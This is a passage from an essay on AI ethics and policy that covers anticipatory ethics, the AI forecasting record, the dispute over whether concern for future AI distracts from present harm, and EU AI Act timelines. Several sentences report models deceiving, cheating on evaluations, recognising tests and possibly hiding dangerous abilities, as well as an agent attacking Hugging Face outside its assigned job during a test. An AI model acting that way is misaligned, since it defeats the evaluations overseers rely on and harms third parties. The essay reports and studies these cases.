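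Nordmann thinks people can recognise reasonable extrapolations by looking at the present, for example by checking whether anyone is funding research based on them. Superhuman AI easily passes this test. Several companies have named it as their goal, and Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, note that developers have announced hundreds of billions of dollars of investment in data centres. Asking whether society should want such AI is therefore closer to what he recommends than to what he attacks, as long as nobody treats its arrival as settled.

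Grunwald later accepted speculation about future technologies, provided writers make clear what kind of knowledge it rests on, but he classed it as exploratory philosophy rather than applied ethics. On that view, Bostrom's scenario of elections full of copied digital voters is worth thinking about but shouldn't be a basis for current electoral law.

### Lazar's technological horizon

Anticipatory ethics is the attempt to identify a technology's ethical problems early enough to shape the technology. Seth Lazar's *Anticipatory AI Ethics* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, defends this approach while accepting much of the criticism of it.

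Some of the objections Lazar considers are moral. Ethicists who discuss very powerful AI may feed the hype, because they partly agree with the people selling it. They may neglect people whom AI harms now. They may also focus so much on the worst outcomes that they have nothing to offer in the more likely case where everyone survives but society changes permanently.

The epistemic objections concern how little anyone can know about future systems. Forecasters often slip into determinism, inferring a technology's effects directly from its properties. Lazar mentions predictions that fake content would destroy democracy by itself, that the internet would inevitably trap people in echo chambers, and that targeted advertising would turn them into puppets. The last prediction relied too heavily on advertisers' claims, since research suggests that targeted advertising has modest effects at best.

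Lazar proposes predicting less. An ethicist can ask what hazards and opportunities would arise if a plausible extension of today's AI gained some capability while institutions stayed roughly as they are. He calls the range of worlds that people can understand in this way the "technological horizon".

AI agents are his main example. They may stall for years because they are too unreliable, learn to use a computer as well as a competent person, or far outperform people at everything. He thinks the more interesting question is how each outcome would affect society. Large platform companies already dominate much of the economy, so capable agents would probably concentrate power further. This reasoning can help a competition authority decide what to monitor, but it is not a prediction that the platforms will win, because the authority might stop them.

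Lazar thinks looking ahead is most useful when a technology is improving quickly, may spread soon after its discovery, could turn out very well or very badly, and can still be influenced. He thinks AI meets all these conditions, though he calls the one about spread contentious. Google's founders needed about five years to bring their search research to hundreds of millions of users, while by 2010 Facebook could apply new research on predicting clicks to 700 million people within months.

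He cites one success of the method, researchers' early warnings that machine learning could discriminate against minorities. He says the harm has been smaller than they warned because developers and others acted on the warnings. That may be true, but it is hard to check, because there would also have been less harm than feared if the warnings had been exaggerated. The warnings also didn't reach everyone, since the biased software that Obermeyer and colleagues studied was already in use in hospitals.

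Lazar also dismisses the objection about hype too quickly. He says that a conditional statement can't plausibly contribute to hype. But Nordmann's complaint is that readers forget the condition, and a company's marketing department has good reason to encourage that.

### Radically transformative AI

Lazar defines transformative AI as AI that rapidly and radically changes almost every part of society and has new capabilities that nobody can foresee in detail. He admits that predicting what it would do for science is like predicting what someone would get from a genie who grants infinite wishes. He generally advises against trying to predict developments that are too far off to foresee.

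However, he suspects that transformative AI lies within it. He thinks such AI will come from systems relevantly similar to today's, and that the rest of the world will look much as it does now when that happens. DeepSeek's R1, from 2025, resembles GPT-2, from 2019, in its basic design, and he expects similar continuity in the future. Today's leading companies will most likely build transformative AI, so people can already influence its builders. Anyone who disagrees, he says, should conclude that the ethics of transformative AI is neither feasible nor urgent.

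However, the comparison with GPT-2 weakens his argument. In 2019, someone who fully understood GPT-2's design would have had little idea that its successors would work alone for hours or break into another company's computers. Ethicists need to foresee how systems will behave, and systems with similar designs can behave very differently.

His point about institutions is stronger but covers a shorter period. If the technology transforms every sector, the world will look familiar when the technology arrives but much less so ten years later. People can reasonably ask now who would own such systems at the start and which laws would bind the owners, but they can say much less about how their grandchildren would live.

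Lazar offers three ways to proceed. The most cautious is to examine a company's own vision for what it leaves out. For example, a company may promise safe superintelligence without having considered how voters would keep control of it. A bolder approach is to identify assumptions that AI would undermine, such as the assumption in most political theories that all persons have roughly equal abilities and depend on one another. The boldest is to try to build a moral and political theory for the new world. He thinks this theory should explain how society would get there from here, because there is much less to argue about if the theory only imagines the result.

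### Acting too early or too late

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described a dilemma that applies to most new technologies. While a technology is young, people can change it easily but can't yet tell what harm it will do. By the time they know, so much depends on it that changing it is slow and expensive.

Leaded petrol, for example, would have been fairly cheap to ban in 1926, when the Surgeon General's committee decided against a ban. By the 1970s, the evidence of harm was much stronger, but refineries and engines relied on lead, and the United States did not finish removing it from petrol for ordinary cars until 1996.

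Some AI products are easier to change than petrol, since a company can alter a chatbot overnight for all its users. But it can't recall a model that millions of people have downloaded, and a software update won't make a school that has stopped teaching essay writing start again.

Bengio and colleagues describe a related "evidence dilemma". AI systems improve quickly, while evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. Governments may entrench measures that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed to serious harm if they wait for conclusive data. Unlike Collingridge's official, who eventually learns the truth about a technology that has stayed much the same, an AI regulator may learn the truth about a model only after its developer has replaced it.

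In Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio* (2026), Bengio says that several concerns were "only theoretical until this year" and that researchers now see early signs of deception, cheating and awareness of being tested. These behaviours make further evidence harder to collect. Bengio and colleagues report that models have become more likely to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in evaluations, so a dangerous ability could go unnoticed before release.

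Deciding in advance what to do if certain evidence appears can ease the dilemma. In 2025, several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, so they added safeguards before release without needing proof that the models were dangerous. Policymakers call such promises "if-then" commitments. Despite the name, they are nearly the opposite of what Nordmann attacks, because companies act only after someone has checked the "if". But if a model detects that it is being tested and hides its ability, the commitment might never take effect.

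This makes other evidence more valuable, such as records of what models do inside companies and after release. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), which summarises points of agreement among AI researchers, recommends more transparency from leading developers and reporting that generates evidence. A reporting requirement is useful whether AI progress speeds up or stalls, and a parliament can repeal it fairly easily.

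### AI as a normal technology

Amadori, Behrens and colleagues (2025) sort expert opinion into three groups in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI*. One expects whoever first builds superintelligence to dominate everyone else. Another expects similar progress but thinks people will lose control of the superintelligence, probably leading to extinction or permanent disempowerment. The third, which they call the "replacement doctrine", expects AI to take over many human tasks without ending civilisation or overturning the balance of power between countries.

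Narayanan and Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) fits best in the third group. It treats inventing a method, turning it into useful products, and getting people and organisations to adopt them as separate steps. Faster invention does little to speed up adoption, because firms have to reorganise their work first. Factories took about 40 years to gain much from electric motors, since owners had to redesign the buildings and retrain the workers. Adoption is slower still where mistakes could do serious harm, as in hospitals. Narayanan and Kapoor also expect many people to end up supervising AI, and they want policy to make society resilient instead of trying to keep AI in a few hands.

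Two reports from 2026 give good evidence for this view. MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (September 2026) reports a study by Demirer, Musolff and Yang in which AI raised programmers' coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no matching rise in downloads. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that 40% of firms with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27% a year earlier, but the share of firms reporting any effect on profits stayed at 37%.

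However, Bengio and colleagues report that people have taken up AI faster than the personal computer. At least 700 million people use leading systems every week, they report, although adoption probably remains below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. Using a chatbot every week is very different from reorganising a factory, so this only slightly weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's argument.

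The attack on Hugging Face is harder to reconcile with the argument that slow adoption offers protection. It happened during a test and did not depend on any firm adopting the agents. Slow adoption limits the harm that AI can do through the jobs people give it, but an agent that acts outside its job can do harm before any customer uses it.

The biggest uncertainty is whether AI will speed up its own development. If it does, the gap between AI laboratories and everyone else could grow very fast. In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic announced that its model Claude "led" 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised the work, and Anthropic's own models produced the ratings.

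In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues gave agents questions from two unpublished papers. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results.

So far, "normal technology" describes the economy better than it describes AI companies. How long that remains true depends more on whether agents learn to do good research than on how many people use chatbots.

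### Objections to AGI as a goal

Blili-Hamelin and colleagues raise a different objection, that the idea of AGI distorts research whether or not anyone achieves it. They argue that vague goals lead to bad science. Without a precise definition of AGI, no experiment can show that a system isn't a step towards it.

They also describe a "Goal Lottery", in which people adopt a goal because of luck or money even though it has little merit. Their examples include OpenAI's economic definition of AGI and researchers' long neglect of deep learning while industry bet on rule-based expert systems. "Generality Debt" is the habit of putting off hard decisions because a general system will supposedly do everything. A company that promises such a system can delay saying what it is for or who should be able to refuse it.

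Blili-Hamelin and colleagues want several specific goals in place of AGI, and they want more disciplines and communities to help choose them. If the field needs a single aim, they suggest supporting and benefiting human beings.

The events of September 2026 fit part of this criticism well, because a very high score on the ARC-AGI-3 test did not settle whether AGI had arrived. OpenAI announced that GPT-6 Astra had saturated the test, but the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that the model was AGI.

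But the pursuit of general systems has also worked remarkably well. Lazar recalls that in mid-2022, many people thought competent language use would require AGI. General-purpose models now use language competently, and people still disagree about whether AGI exists. Their success is hard to reconcile with the view that specific goals always produce better research, and the disagreement makes it hard to treat "AGI" as a definite milestone.

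The long-run claim can still be made without the term. A citizens' panel could discuss whether it wants machines that sentence criminals, run companies or raise children better than people do. Each question is specific enough to answer, and the answer may differ from one to the next.

### The forecasting record

The Forecasting Research Institute ran a forecasting tournament in 2022 for subject experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent record of predicting world events. *AI 2027*, a scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, describes AI becoming a superhuman programmer in March 2027. The project later graded its own predictions for 2025. Metaculus is a website that combines its users' forecasts. The table also includes a well-known prediction by the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton.

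| Forecast | What it said | What happened, or the later estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Hinton, 2016 | Stop training radiologists, because AI will outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten | Hospitals still need radiologists |
| Forecasting Research Institute, 2022 | Chance of AI winning gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025: 2.3% (superforecasters), 8.6% (experts) | AI systems reached gold-medal standard in July 2025 |
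| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | Superhuman programmer in March 2027 | In 2025, measurable progress ran at roughly 65% of the predicted pace |
| Metaculus, "first general AI system" | In 2020, about 50 years away; in late 2024, 2031 | In July 2026, October 2032 |

Many forecasters underestimated how soon AI could do well-defined tasks and overestimated how soon it would change professions or elections. Hinton may have been partly right about what the machines could do, but radiologists do more than read images, and hospitals change slowly. A few famous cases can't establish a rule, though, and *AI 2027* overestimated the pace of even measurable progress.

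How much a forecasting error matters depends on the decision. If AI progresses at 65% of the pace *AI 2027* predicted, a superhuman programmer would take about 35 months to develop instead of 23, and would arrive in early 2028. That error of about a year is serious for an investor but small for a parliament that needs three years to pass a law.

Some of the disagreement about dates comes from different definitions. On the same day in July 2026, Metaculus users forecast August 2028 for "weakly general AI", which must pass a few tests of language, reasoning and game-playing, and October 2032 for the "first general AI system", which must also assemble a model car. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (June 2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked about AI that beats a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. If such AI arrives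 before 2100, the median expert expects it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Judging by recent benchmark results, the institute thinks its median expert is substantially underestimating progress.

### Claims firm enough to guide policy

No date in this record is reliable enough to base a law on. Bengio and colleagues think that by 2030 progress could plausibly slow or stop, continue at its current rate, or accelerate dramatically. A legislator can check a bill against all three possibilities. A duty to report serious incidents makes sense in each of them, but a law that bans a particular model by name is useless if progress accelerates, and a plan to replace half the civil service with AI by 2030 fails if progress stalls.

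Claims about the present are firmer than forecasts. Companies are spending enormous sums trying to build broadly superhuman AI, and pre-release tests have become less reliable. Together, these claims are enough to justify asking developers what they intend to build and how they would know it was safe.

Conditional claims can also be firm when they depend more on institutions than on machines. If a few firms own the systems that do most of the work, workers will lose bargaining power unless the law gives them another source of it. People know enough about wages and ownership to say this without knowing how the systems will function. They know far less about whether a system much cleverer than its makers would obey them, and any exact figure for the risk of extinction is estimated by judgment.

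The case for asking whether society wants such AI doesn't depend on the fastest forecasts. Even the institute's panel, whose forecasts were comparatively slow, gave a median 80% chance that most of its members would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Its definition of AGI excludes physical and unpaid activities, but sets a higher bar for desk work than broadly superhuman AI would have to meet. Both 2032 and 2050 fall within the likely career of a surgeon who starts training in 2026.

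## Whether concern for future AI draws attention from present harm

When a parliament debates whether society wants broadly superhuman AI, it has less time to discuss hiring software. Critics think that concern for future AI has drawn attention away from people whom AI harms now, and that this has happened on a large scale. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the best-known version of this criticism, a 2023 *Nature* editorial that urged people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

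The distraction argument has four premises:

1. Attention, money and political time for AI are limited.
2. Talk of future catastrophe takes up a large share of them.
3. Present harm therefore gets less than it otherwise would.
4. AI companies gain from this, so they have a reason to encourage the talk.

### The critics' case

*The Politics Of Superintelligence* (O'Sullivan, Noema, 2025) starts with workers who already face problems. Handheld devices direct Amazon warehouse workers and monitor their toilet breaks. Content moderators, mostly in poorer countries, watch child abuse and other violence so that AI can learn to filter it, and the work traumatises them. Ordinary politics could help both groups, but O'Sullivan thinks the prospect of superintelligence makes it look trivial. Few people will fight to reorganise a warehouse if they believe all work is about to disappear.

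He also complains that young researchers go into work on superintelligence because of the funding, and that governments have done something similar. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI mentioned discrimination and labour, but it placed its strongest duties on developers of the largest models.

In AlgorithmWatch's more conciliatory position paper, *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, Loi, Müller and Spielkamp (2025) accept that long-term risks matter and that research on them could in theory help with present accountability, and vice versa. They object to longtermists' expected-value calculations, which let future lives outweigh any present injustice, so that "one framework is designed to override the other". They add that longtermism has financial backing. The foundation Open Philanthropy has directed $336 million to AI safety research focused on alignment, and one of its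 fellowships placed an adviser with Senator Martin Heinrich, who later helped lead the US Senate's work on AI policy.

This is a fair objection to anyone who decides every question by expected value. It is weaker against the long-run claim, which doesn't depend on longtermism.

The critics also share some ground with supporters of the long-run claim. O'Sullivan says that people who accept AGI as inevitable stop asking whether anyone should build it. Loi and colleagues complain that the debate has moved from what kinds of AI people want to how to align a superintelligence that is supposedly coming.

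### Whether attention is fixed

Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, points out that the amount of attention for AI and its effects on society may not be fixed. If it were, more attention for one problem would mean less for another. But frightening news may make people care more about AI in general, and some of the extra attention may go to present harm.

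Suppose a newspaper runs ten stories a month about the dangers of AI, and eight are about present harm. After a scare about extinction, it runs 20 a month, and ten are about present harm. The share on present harm has fallen from 80% to 50%, but the number has risen from eight to ten. The additional stories have displaced coverage of other subjects, perhaps sports.

Officials have limited time. A committee can meet only so many times before an election, and an inspector who is testing a model for dangerous knowledge of biology can't check a landlord's screening software at the same time. The premise that concern for future AI draws attention from present harm is therefore more plausible for officials' time than for public interest. It is also more plausible this year than over ten years, because a government can hire more inspectors over the longer period.

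### How much of the news is about catastrophe

*Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) covers English-language news from 27 countries, published between January 2022 and October 2024. The researchers used GPT-4o to find 16,312 articles that reported negative effects of AI and to sort those effects into categories. An article could fall into more than one category.

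| Category | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Job losses, election misinformation | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy violations, discrimination | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, damage to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, harassment | 8.3% |
| Existential | Extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Energy and water use | 1.9% |

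Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13.0% of the articles, almost twice the share for existential risk. The other categories include some future harms, since a story about job losses may concern jobs that still exist. The researchers could retrieve only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, and an average over almost three years can hide a few months of heavy coverage of existential risk. They also counted stories without measuring their prominence. Even so, these figures make it hard to argue that catastrophe has dominated the coverage.

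Concern about future AI doesn't seem to dominate public attention either. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that campaigns about extinction have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises when the subject is jobs, relationships or mental health. Ministers and foundations may respond differently, and O'Sullivan complains largely about them. He mentions the British government's Frontier AI Taskforce, now part of the AI Security Institute, whose work centres on extreme risks.

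### What the survey experiments found

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests the third premise most directly. It reports three online experiments run in 2024 with 10,800 people. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans.

Some participants read five headlines, each with a short introduction, about AI as an existential threat. Others read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the New York Times to keep the writing style consistent across topics. Participants then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much each would matter if it happened.

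The table shows the estimated effect of the existential headlines, in points on the scale.

| Participants' rating | Scale | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1–5 | +0.28 | | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1–5 | +0.18 | | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1–10 | | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1–10 | | −0.42 | +0.11 |

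The headlines made people more worried about existential harm. If they also distracted people from immediate harm, the estimates in the other three rows should be negative, but only one is. In Study 2, people who had read about extinction thought immediate harm would matter less. That result narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses they tested, and it did not appear in the larger Study 3. After the same correction, the only significant effect on views of immediate harm was the increase of 0.18 in Study 1. In every group of Study 3, people considered immediate harm more likely than existential harm.

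Häggström describes an earlier experiment by Friedrich, in which people who had first read about AI safety gave more support to tackling the problems that AI ethicists study.

These are good experiments, but participants could rate every risk highly, whereas people have limited time to act on their concerns. Someone who gives bias and extinction nine out of ten each may still have only one evening to write to her representative. The participants also read a few headlines once, while critics are worried about years of speeches, grants and summits. Hoes's wording in the University of Zurich's announcement is more careful than the article's title, saying that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically" at the expense of alertness to present problems.

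### Policy, searches and funding

In spring 2023, GPT-4 came out and two open letters made human extinction from AI a mainstream subject. Grunewald, an AI governance researcher, looked for signs that attention to present harms had declined that year.

One researcher found few signs that concern about future AI had drawn attention from present harm. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Google searches for AI ethics organisations and for most present harms held steady or rose. In a statistical model of those searches, interest in existential risk had no clear effect on interest in most other topics, though it was associated with less interest in copyright and more in the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI. Funding also held up. In August 2023, the Ford Foundation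 granted the league $1.33 million over three years, compared with a 2021 grant of $570,000 over five years.

Britain's AI Safety Summit that November is better evidence for the critics, because it concentrated on extreme risks. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, reply that international meetings naturally deal with global dangers, just as climate summits discuss warming and leave habitat loss to others. They also point to California, where Governor Gavin Newsom signed several bills on deepfakes in 2024 but vetoed one on catastrophic risks from the largest models. They conclude that the distraction argument is largely unsupported, though they accept that some distraction is possible. (Uuk works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on such risks.)

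None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of extinction. ChatGPT had raised interest in every AI topic, so grants for work on bias might have risen even faster if nobody had mentioned superintelligence. Häggström, who says he works mostly on AI safety, acknowledges that such confounders prevent any strong conclusion. The evidence is enough to reject the claim that present harms stopped getting attention in 2023, but not the claim that they got less than they otherwise would have.

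It also leaves out two important resources, legislators' time and researchers' careers. O'Sullivan gives no figures for his claim about young researchers, but more recent publication data come closer to testing it. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, found 2,959 papers purely on ethics and 2,874 purely on safety at 12 major conferences between 2020 and 2025. Safety research has evidently not replaced ethics research, but a count of papers doesn't show how many safety researchers would otherwise have studied bias.

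Researchers could investigate this further by counting the hours that parliamentary committees spent on present harms and on future AI before and after spring 2023, or by following doctoral students who applied for grants in both areas. If hearings on hiring software became rarer just as hearings on extinction multiplied, that would be much stronger evidence of distraction than any survey result.

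### Whether companies gain from the warnings

O'Sullivan thinks companies benefit from warnings that AI might destroy humanity. Such warnings make the people who build AI seem indispensable, huge investments seem justified, and a rule about warehouse scanners seem petty. Loi and colleagues add that warnings about the distant future cost companies little, because profits are safe if AI stays under control and won't matter if it doesn't. In the meantime, a company can point to its safety research and avoid answering for the harm its products do now.

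Swoboda and colleagues doubt that warnings about future AI attracted investment. Funding for generative AI grew almost eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for that growth. Tobacco and energy companies usually played down the dangers of their products, because alarm invites regulation. In 2024, whistleblowers at OpenAI alleged that the company had used restrictive agreements to stop employees from alerting regulators to safety risks. Such agreements would be odd for a company that relied on fear as advertising.

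Warnings about future AI have also become riskier for AI companies since AlgorithmWatch published its paper in September 2025. A year later, Sanders and Casar proposed a bill to ban superintelligence. When a danger leads politicians to try to outlaw a company's main goal, warnings about it threaten the company's business model.

Companies can also gain from the distraction argument. Nick Clegg, then Meta's president of global affairs, said that current problems deserved full attention and was sceptical about speculative predictions. He may have been sincere, but a firm racing to build more powerful models has an obvious interest in less discussion of where they might lead.

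A warning can be true even if the person giving it profits from it. A locksmith profits when people fear burglars, but people can check his claims against the crime figures. His interest is a reason not to let him write the town's security rules. Similarly, the commercial motive is a good argument against letting AI companies define the risks and regulate themselves, but a poor argument against studying the risks.

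### The reverse charge

Some supporters of the long-run claim make the opposite complaint, that focusing too much on current defects leaves governments unprepared for future AI. Cross's review of Susskind's book contains a similar warning.

Häggström found that demands for the other side to be quiet come overwhelmingly from people in AI ethics, though he had expected them from both sides. The safety researchers he talks to are annoyed mainly at being told to stop. Hinton, for instance, considers replacement by smarter machines a more serious threat than discrimination, but says that people must confront discrimination urgently. Häggström's account is an impression, and he is on one side of the dispute. It also covers only who complains, and a subject can lose attention without anyone complaining.

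The evidence for crowding out is even weaker here than for the distraction argument. Existential risk's small share of the news doesn't show that stories about bias displaced it. Newsom's veto is slightly better evidence, since he argued that the bill overlooked risks from smaller models. But he also worried about burdening California's companies, and the following year he signed a milder law on the most powerful models. Hoes and Gilardi could test for crowding out with their existing data, because one of their groups read only about immediate harms, but the estimates in their article are for the existential headlines.

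People who want more debate about superhuman AI can fairly say that the topic gets little space, but they can't yet attribute this to work on present harm.

### Two fields that seldom work together

The dispute is partly between two research communities. AI safety researchers work mostly on keeping very capable systems under control, while AI ethics researchers work mostly on bias, privacy, accountability and other effects of systems in use. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2022 that the two communities "despise each other".

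Roytburg and Miller tried to measure the distance between AI safety and AI ethics researchers by mapping co-authorship in 6,442 papers, which they selected from more than 100,000 using keywords and a language model. By their count, 83.1% of collaborations were between researchers in the same camp. Only 16.9% of pairs of one safety and one ethics researcher were within five co-authorship links of each other, compared with 21.5% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the researchers' labels at random.

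Other results in the paper make the gap look smaller. Of the researchers with at least two papers in the sample, 51% had used keywords from both fields. Roytburg and Miller conclude that contact between the camps depends on a few people, but nearly all of this dependence comes from the way co-authorship works in general, where a few people write with many others. The best-connected 5% of authors lie on 88.1% of the shortest routes between the camps, and the figure was still 86.4% when Roytburg and Miller shuffled the labels.

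A split between fields also does not show that one is drawing attention from the other. Heart surgeons and skin specialists seldom write papers together, and patients are not obviously worse off. The split does harm when a problem falls between the fields. The attack on Hugging Face, for example, was a failure of control, but it also harmed a company and raised the question of who should be held responsible.

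### Judging a risk and the politics of risk

The dispute persists partly because people are arguing about different things. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, distinguish judging a risk from the politics of risk. Judging a risk means estimating how likely something is and how bad it would be. The politics of risk concerns what happens when people talk about it, such as who gains authority and which rules a parliament delays.

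For the first task, they recommend the methods that companies already use. In a tentative example, they rate extinction as unlikely but extremely serious, and bias as almost certain but less serious overall. A chemical company deals with a spill today while preparing for a time when its whole business becomes unviable, and neither job makes the other pointless. Recognising a risk doesn't commit anyone to drastic action. A government might decide to reduce the risk, stop the activity that causes it, or tolerate it for now.

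This doesn't answer the linguist Emily Bender, who says that people warning of extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harm. Her objection is political, so no estimate of the probability of extinction could refute it, nor is it evidence that the risk is small. Someone could think that extinction is a real possibility and still resent that executives dominate the discussion.

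Sætra and Danaher recognise that the separation can't be complete, because some critics regard even the choice of which risks to assess as political. Häggström puts more weight on the first task. He argues that if existential risk is a "ghost story", as the AI ethicist Meredith Whittaker calls it, money spent on it should go elsewhere, but if it is real, silencing the discussion is dangerous. He is right that whether the risk is real matters most for deciding how much attention the subject deserves. But people who agreed on the probability could still disagree about whom to trust with the problem.

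Häggström also wants to abandon the labels "near-term" and "long-term". In 2020, the most ambitious forecast of transformative AI put the median date about three decades away. By 2024, many estimates were under ten years. He finds it confusing to call something "long-term" if leading experts think it may happen this decade. The labels also make the distraction argument seem stronger, because they suggest that the future problem can wait.

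Shorter forecasts may be wrong, but that supports his proposal, since a label that has to change with every new forecast isn't much use. Most critics mainly doubt whether the danger exists, so "well established" and "speculative" would describe the disagreement better than a date does.

### Agreeing on policies without agreeing on reasons

In 2019, Stephen Cave and Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh argued that dividing AI's problems into near-term and long-term ones was a mistake, because the two overlap. In 2021, Charlotte Stix and Matthijs Maas suggested how people focused on either kind might cooperate without settling their differences. They borrowed the legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement", in which people support the same decision for different reasons.

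Sætra and Danaher mention audits of algorithms and bans on military AI as possible areas of agreement. A campaigner against discrimination wants auditors to examine a company's hiring model, and a safety researcher wants them to test whether the company's newest model deceives users. Both can support a law that protects auditors from lawsuits and gives them access to models. Once auditing is in place, they will disagree again about what to test first.

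Roytburg and Miller propose that safety researchers and ethicists work together. A single test could check both whether a model resists attempts to bypass its safeguards and whether it treats different groups fairly. Safety researchers' methods for examining the inside of a model could help ethicists find the source of a bias, and ethicists' experience of consulting affected communities could help decide whose values an aligned system should follow.

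Loi and colleagues give people who worry about extinction another reason to care about present harm. Human rights violations can weaken democracy, and weakened democracies may be unable to cooperate against a global threat. They admit that this chain of events needs more research, but it is at least as easy to imagine as many machine takeover scenarios.

### When the two agendas conflict

Some choices can't satisfy everyone. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of training data. A developer might assign a team to remove racist and abusive text from it, which should make the model less offensive to current users. Someone who mainly fears losing control of AI may think this achieves almost nothing, because a system can learn dangerous goals from polite text. They would rather have the team test the model for deception. The developer could settle this particular dispute by hiring a second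 team.

More funding won't settle the dispute over whether to publish a powerful model for anyone to download. Publication lets a university or a small charity test the model for bias without the company's permission, and it keeps a few firms from controlling AI. People worried about misuse or loss of control think those same properties make publication dangerous, because nobody can recall the copies if the model turns out to help with biological weapons.

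A regulator could give approved researchers secure access to the model without publishing it. That would allow many of the tests for bias, but somebody would have to choose the researchers, and the company would still control the model. Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends on how dangerous the model is. The case for publication is strong if the model can do little harm in anyone's hands, but a charity's wish to test a model independently does not justify releasing one that could help to start a pandemic.

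## How current laws divide their attention between present and future systems

Legislators have so far written three kinds of rule into AI laws and bills. Rules on present uses govern what people do with existing systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. Threshold rules impose duties only above a stated level of capability, computing power or developer size. Rules on building determine whether anyone may make a certain kind of system.

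Only a rule on building AI would settle the question in the long-run claim. No major AI law in force in December 2026 appears to contain such a rule for broadly superhuman AI, and the bills that would ban these systems have not become law. Lawmakers have focused on present uses and on thresholds.

### What the EU postponed and what it began to enforce

The European Union's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, and its parts take effect at different times. The dates in the table come mainly from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

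| Part of the AI Act | Kind of rule | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Bans on practices such as social scoring | Present use | In effect since February 2025 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual images of real people without consent | Present use | In effect since 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for high-risk uses, such as hiring, credit and policing | Present use | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
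| Duties for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices and toys | Present use | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Duties for the most advanced general-purpose models | Threshold | In effect since August 2025, enforceable since August 2026 |

The high-risk duties matter most to the rejected job applicant. Providers of hiring software will have to manage its risks, check their data for bias and make human oversight possible. An employer can't necessarily escape the high-risk rules by having a manager sign the decision. According to Legal 500's *AI In HR* (2026), the European Commission's draft guidance looks at how much the software actually influences the outcome.

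These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026. Six days earlier, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect and delayed them by 16 months. According to the recitals, the delay was due to technical standards that were not ready and national authorities that governments had not yet set up.

The delay will last longer for some people, because a system already on the market before the new date is exempt from the duties unless its design changes significantly. A company that first sells a CV-ranking program in November 2027 could still be selling it unchanged in 2029 without meeting them. Software meant for public authorities has to comply by August 2030. Laws on discrimination and data protection still apply, so the applicant has some remedy, but she may lack documents that would help her prove her case.

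The Commission's powers over the most advanced models took effect on schedule. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, it has been able since 2 August to evaluate these models, restrict access to them and fine their developers up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. Developers must test the models, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can also ask a developer to withdraw or recall a model, under *Article 93* (AI Act Service Desk).

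Within one week, the EU postponed its rules for hiring software and began enforcing its rules for the most powerful models. A supporter of the distraction argument might see this as evidence of the distraction that the survey experiments did not find.

The recitals suggest a more mundane explanation. High-risk duties will apply to many firms in very different sectors and require standards for each sector and authorities in 27 countries. The duties on advanced models apply to a handful of companies, according to the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024), and one office in Brussels enforces them.

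The Omnibus also strengthened some protections against present harm. It widened the permission to process sensitive data, such as ethnicity, where that is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. It added the ban on non-consensual sexual images and child abuse material. The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026) reports fines of up to 7% of turnover for breaking the ban, more than twice the maximum for developers of advanced models. Legislators evidently still cared about present harm but found it easier to ban one practice than to make thousands of firms test and document their software.

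William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that even this ban does not cover a system just because it can make such images. A company may sell an image generator that could produce them as long as making them isn't its purpose and its safeguards are good enough. According to the recitals, the ban also should not stop anyone from developing the underlying ability.

### Harm before a product reaches the market

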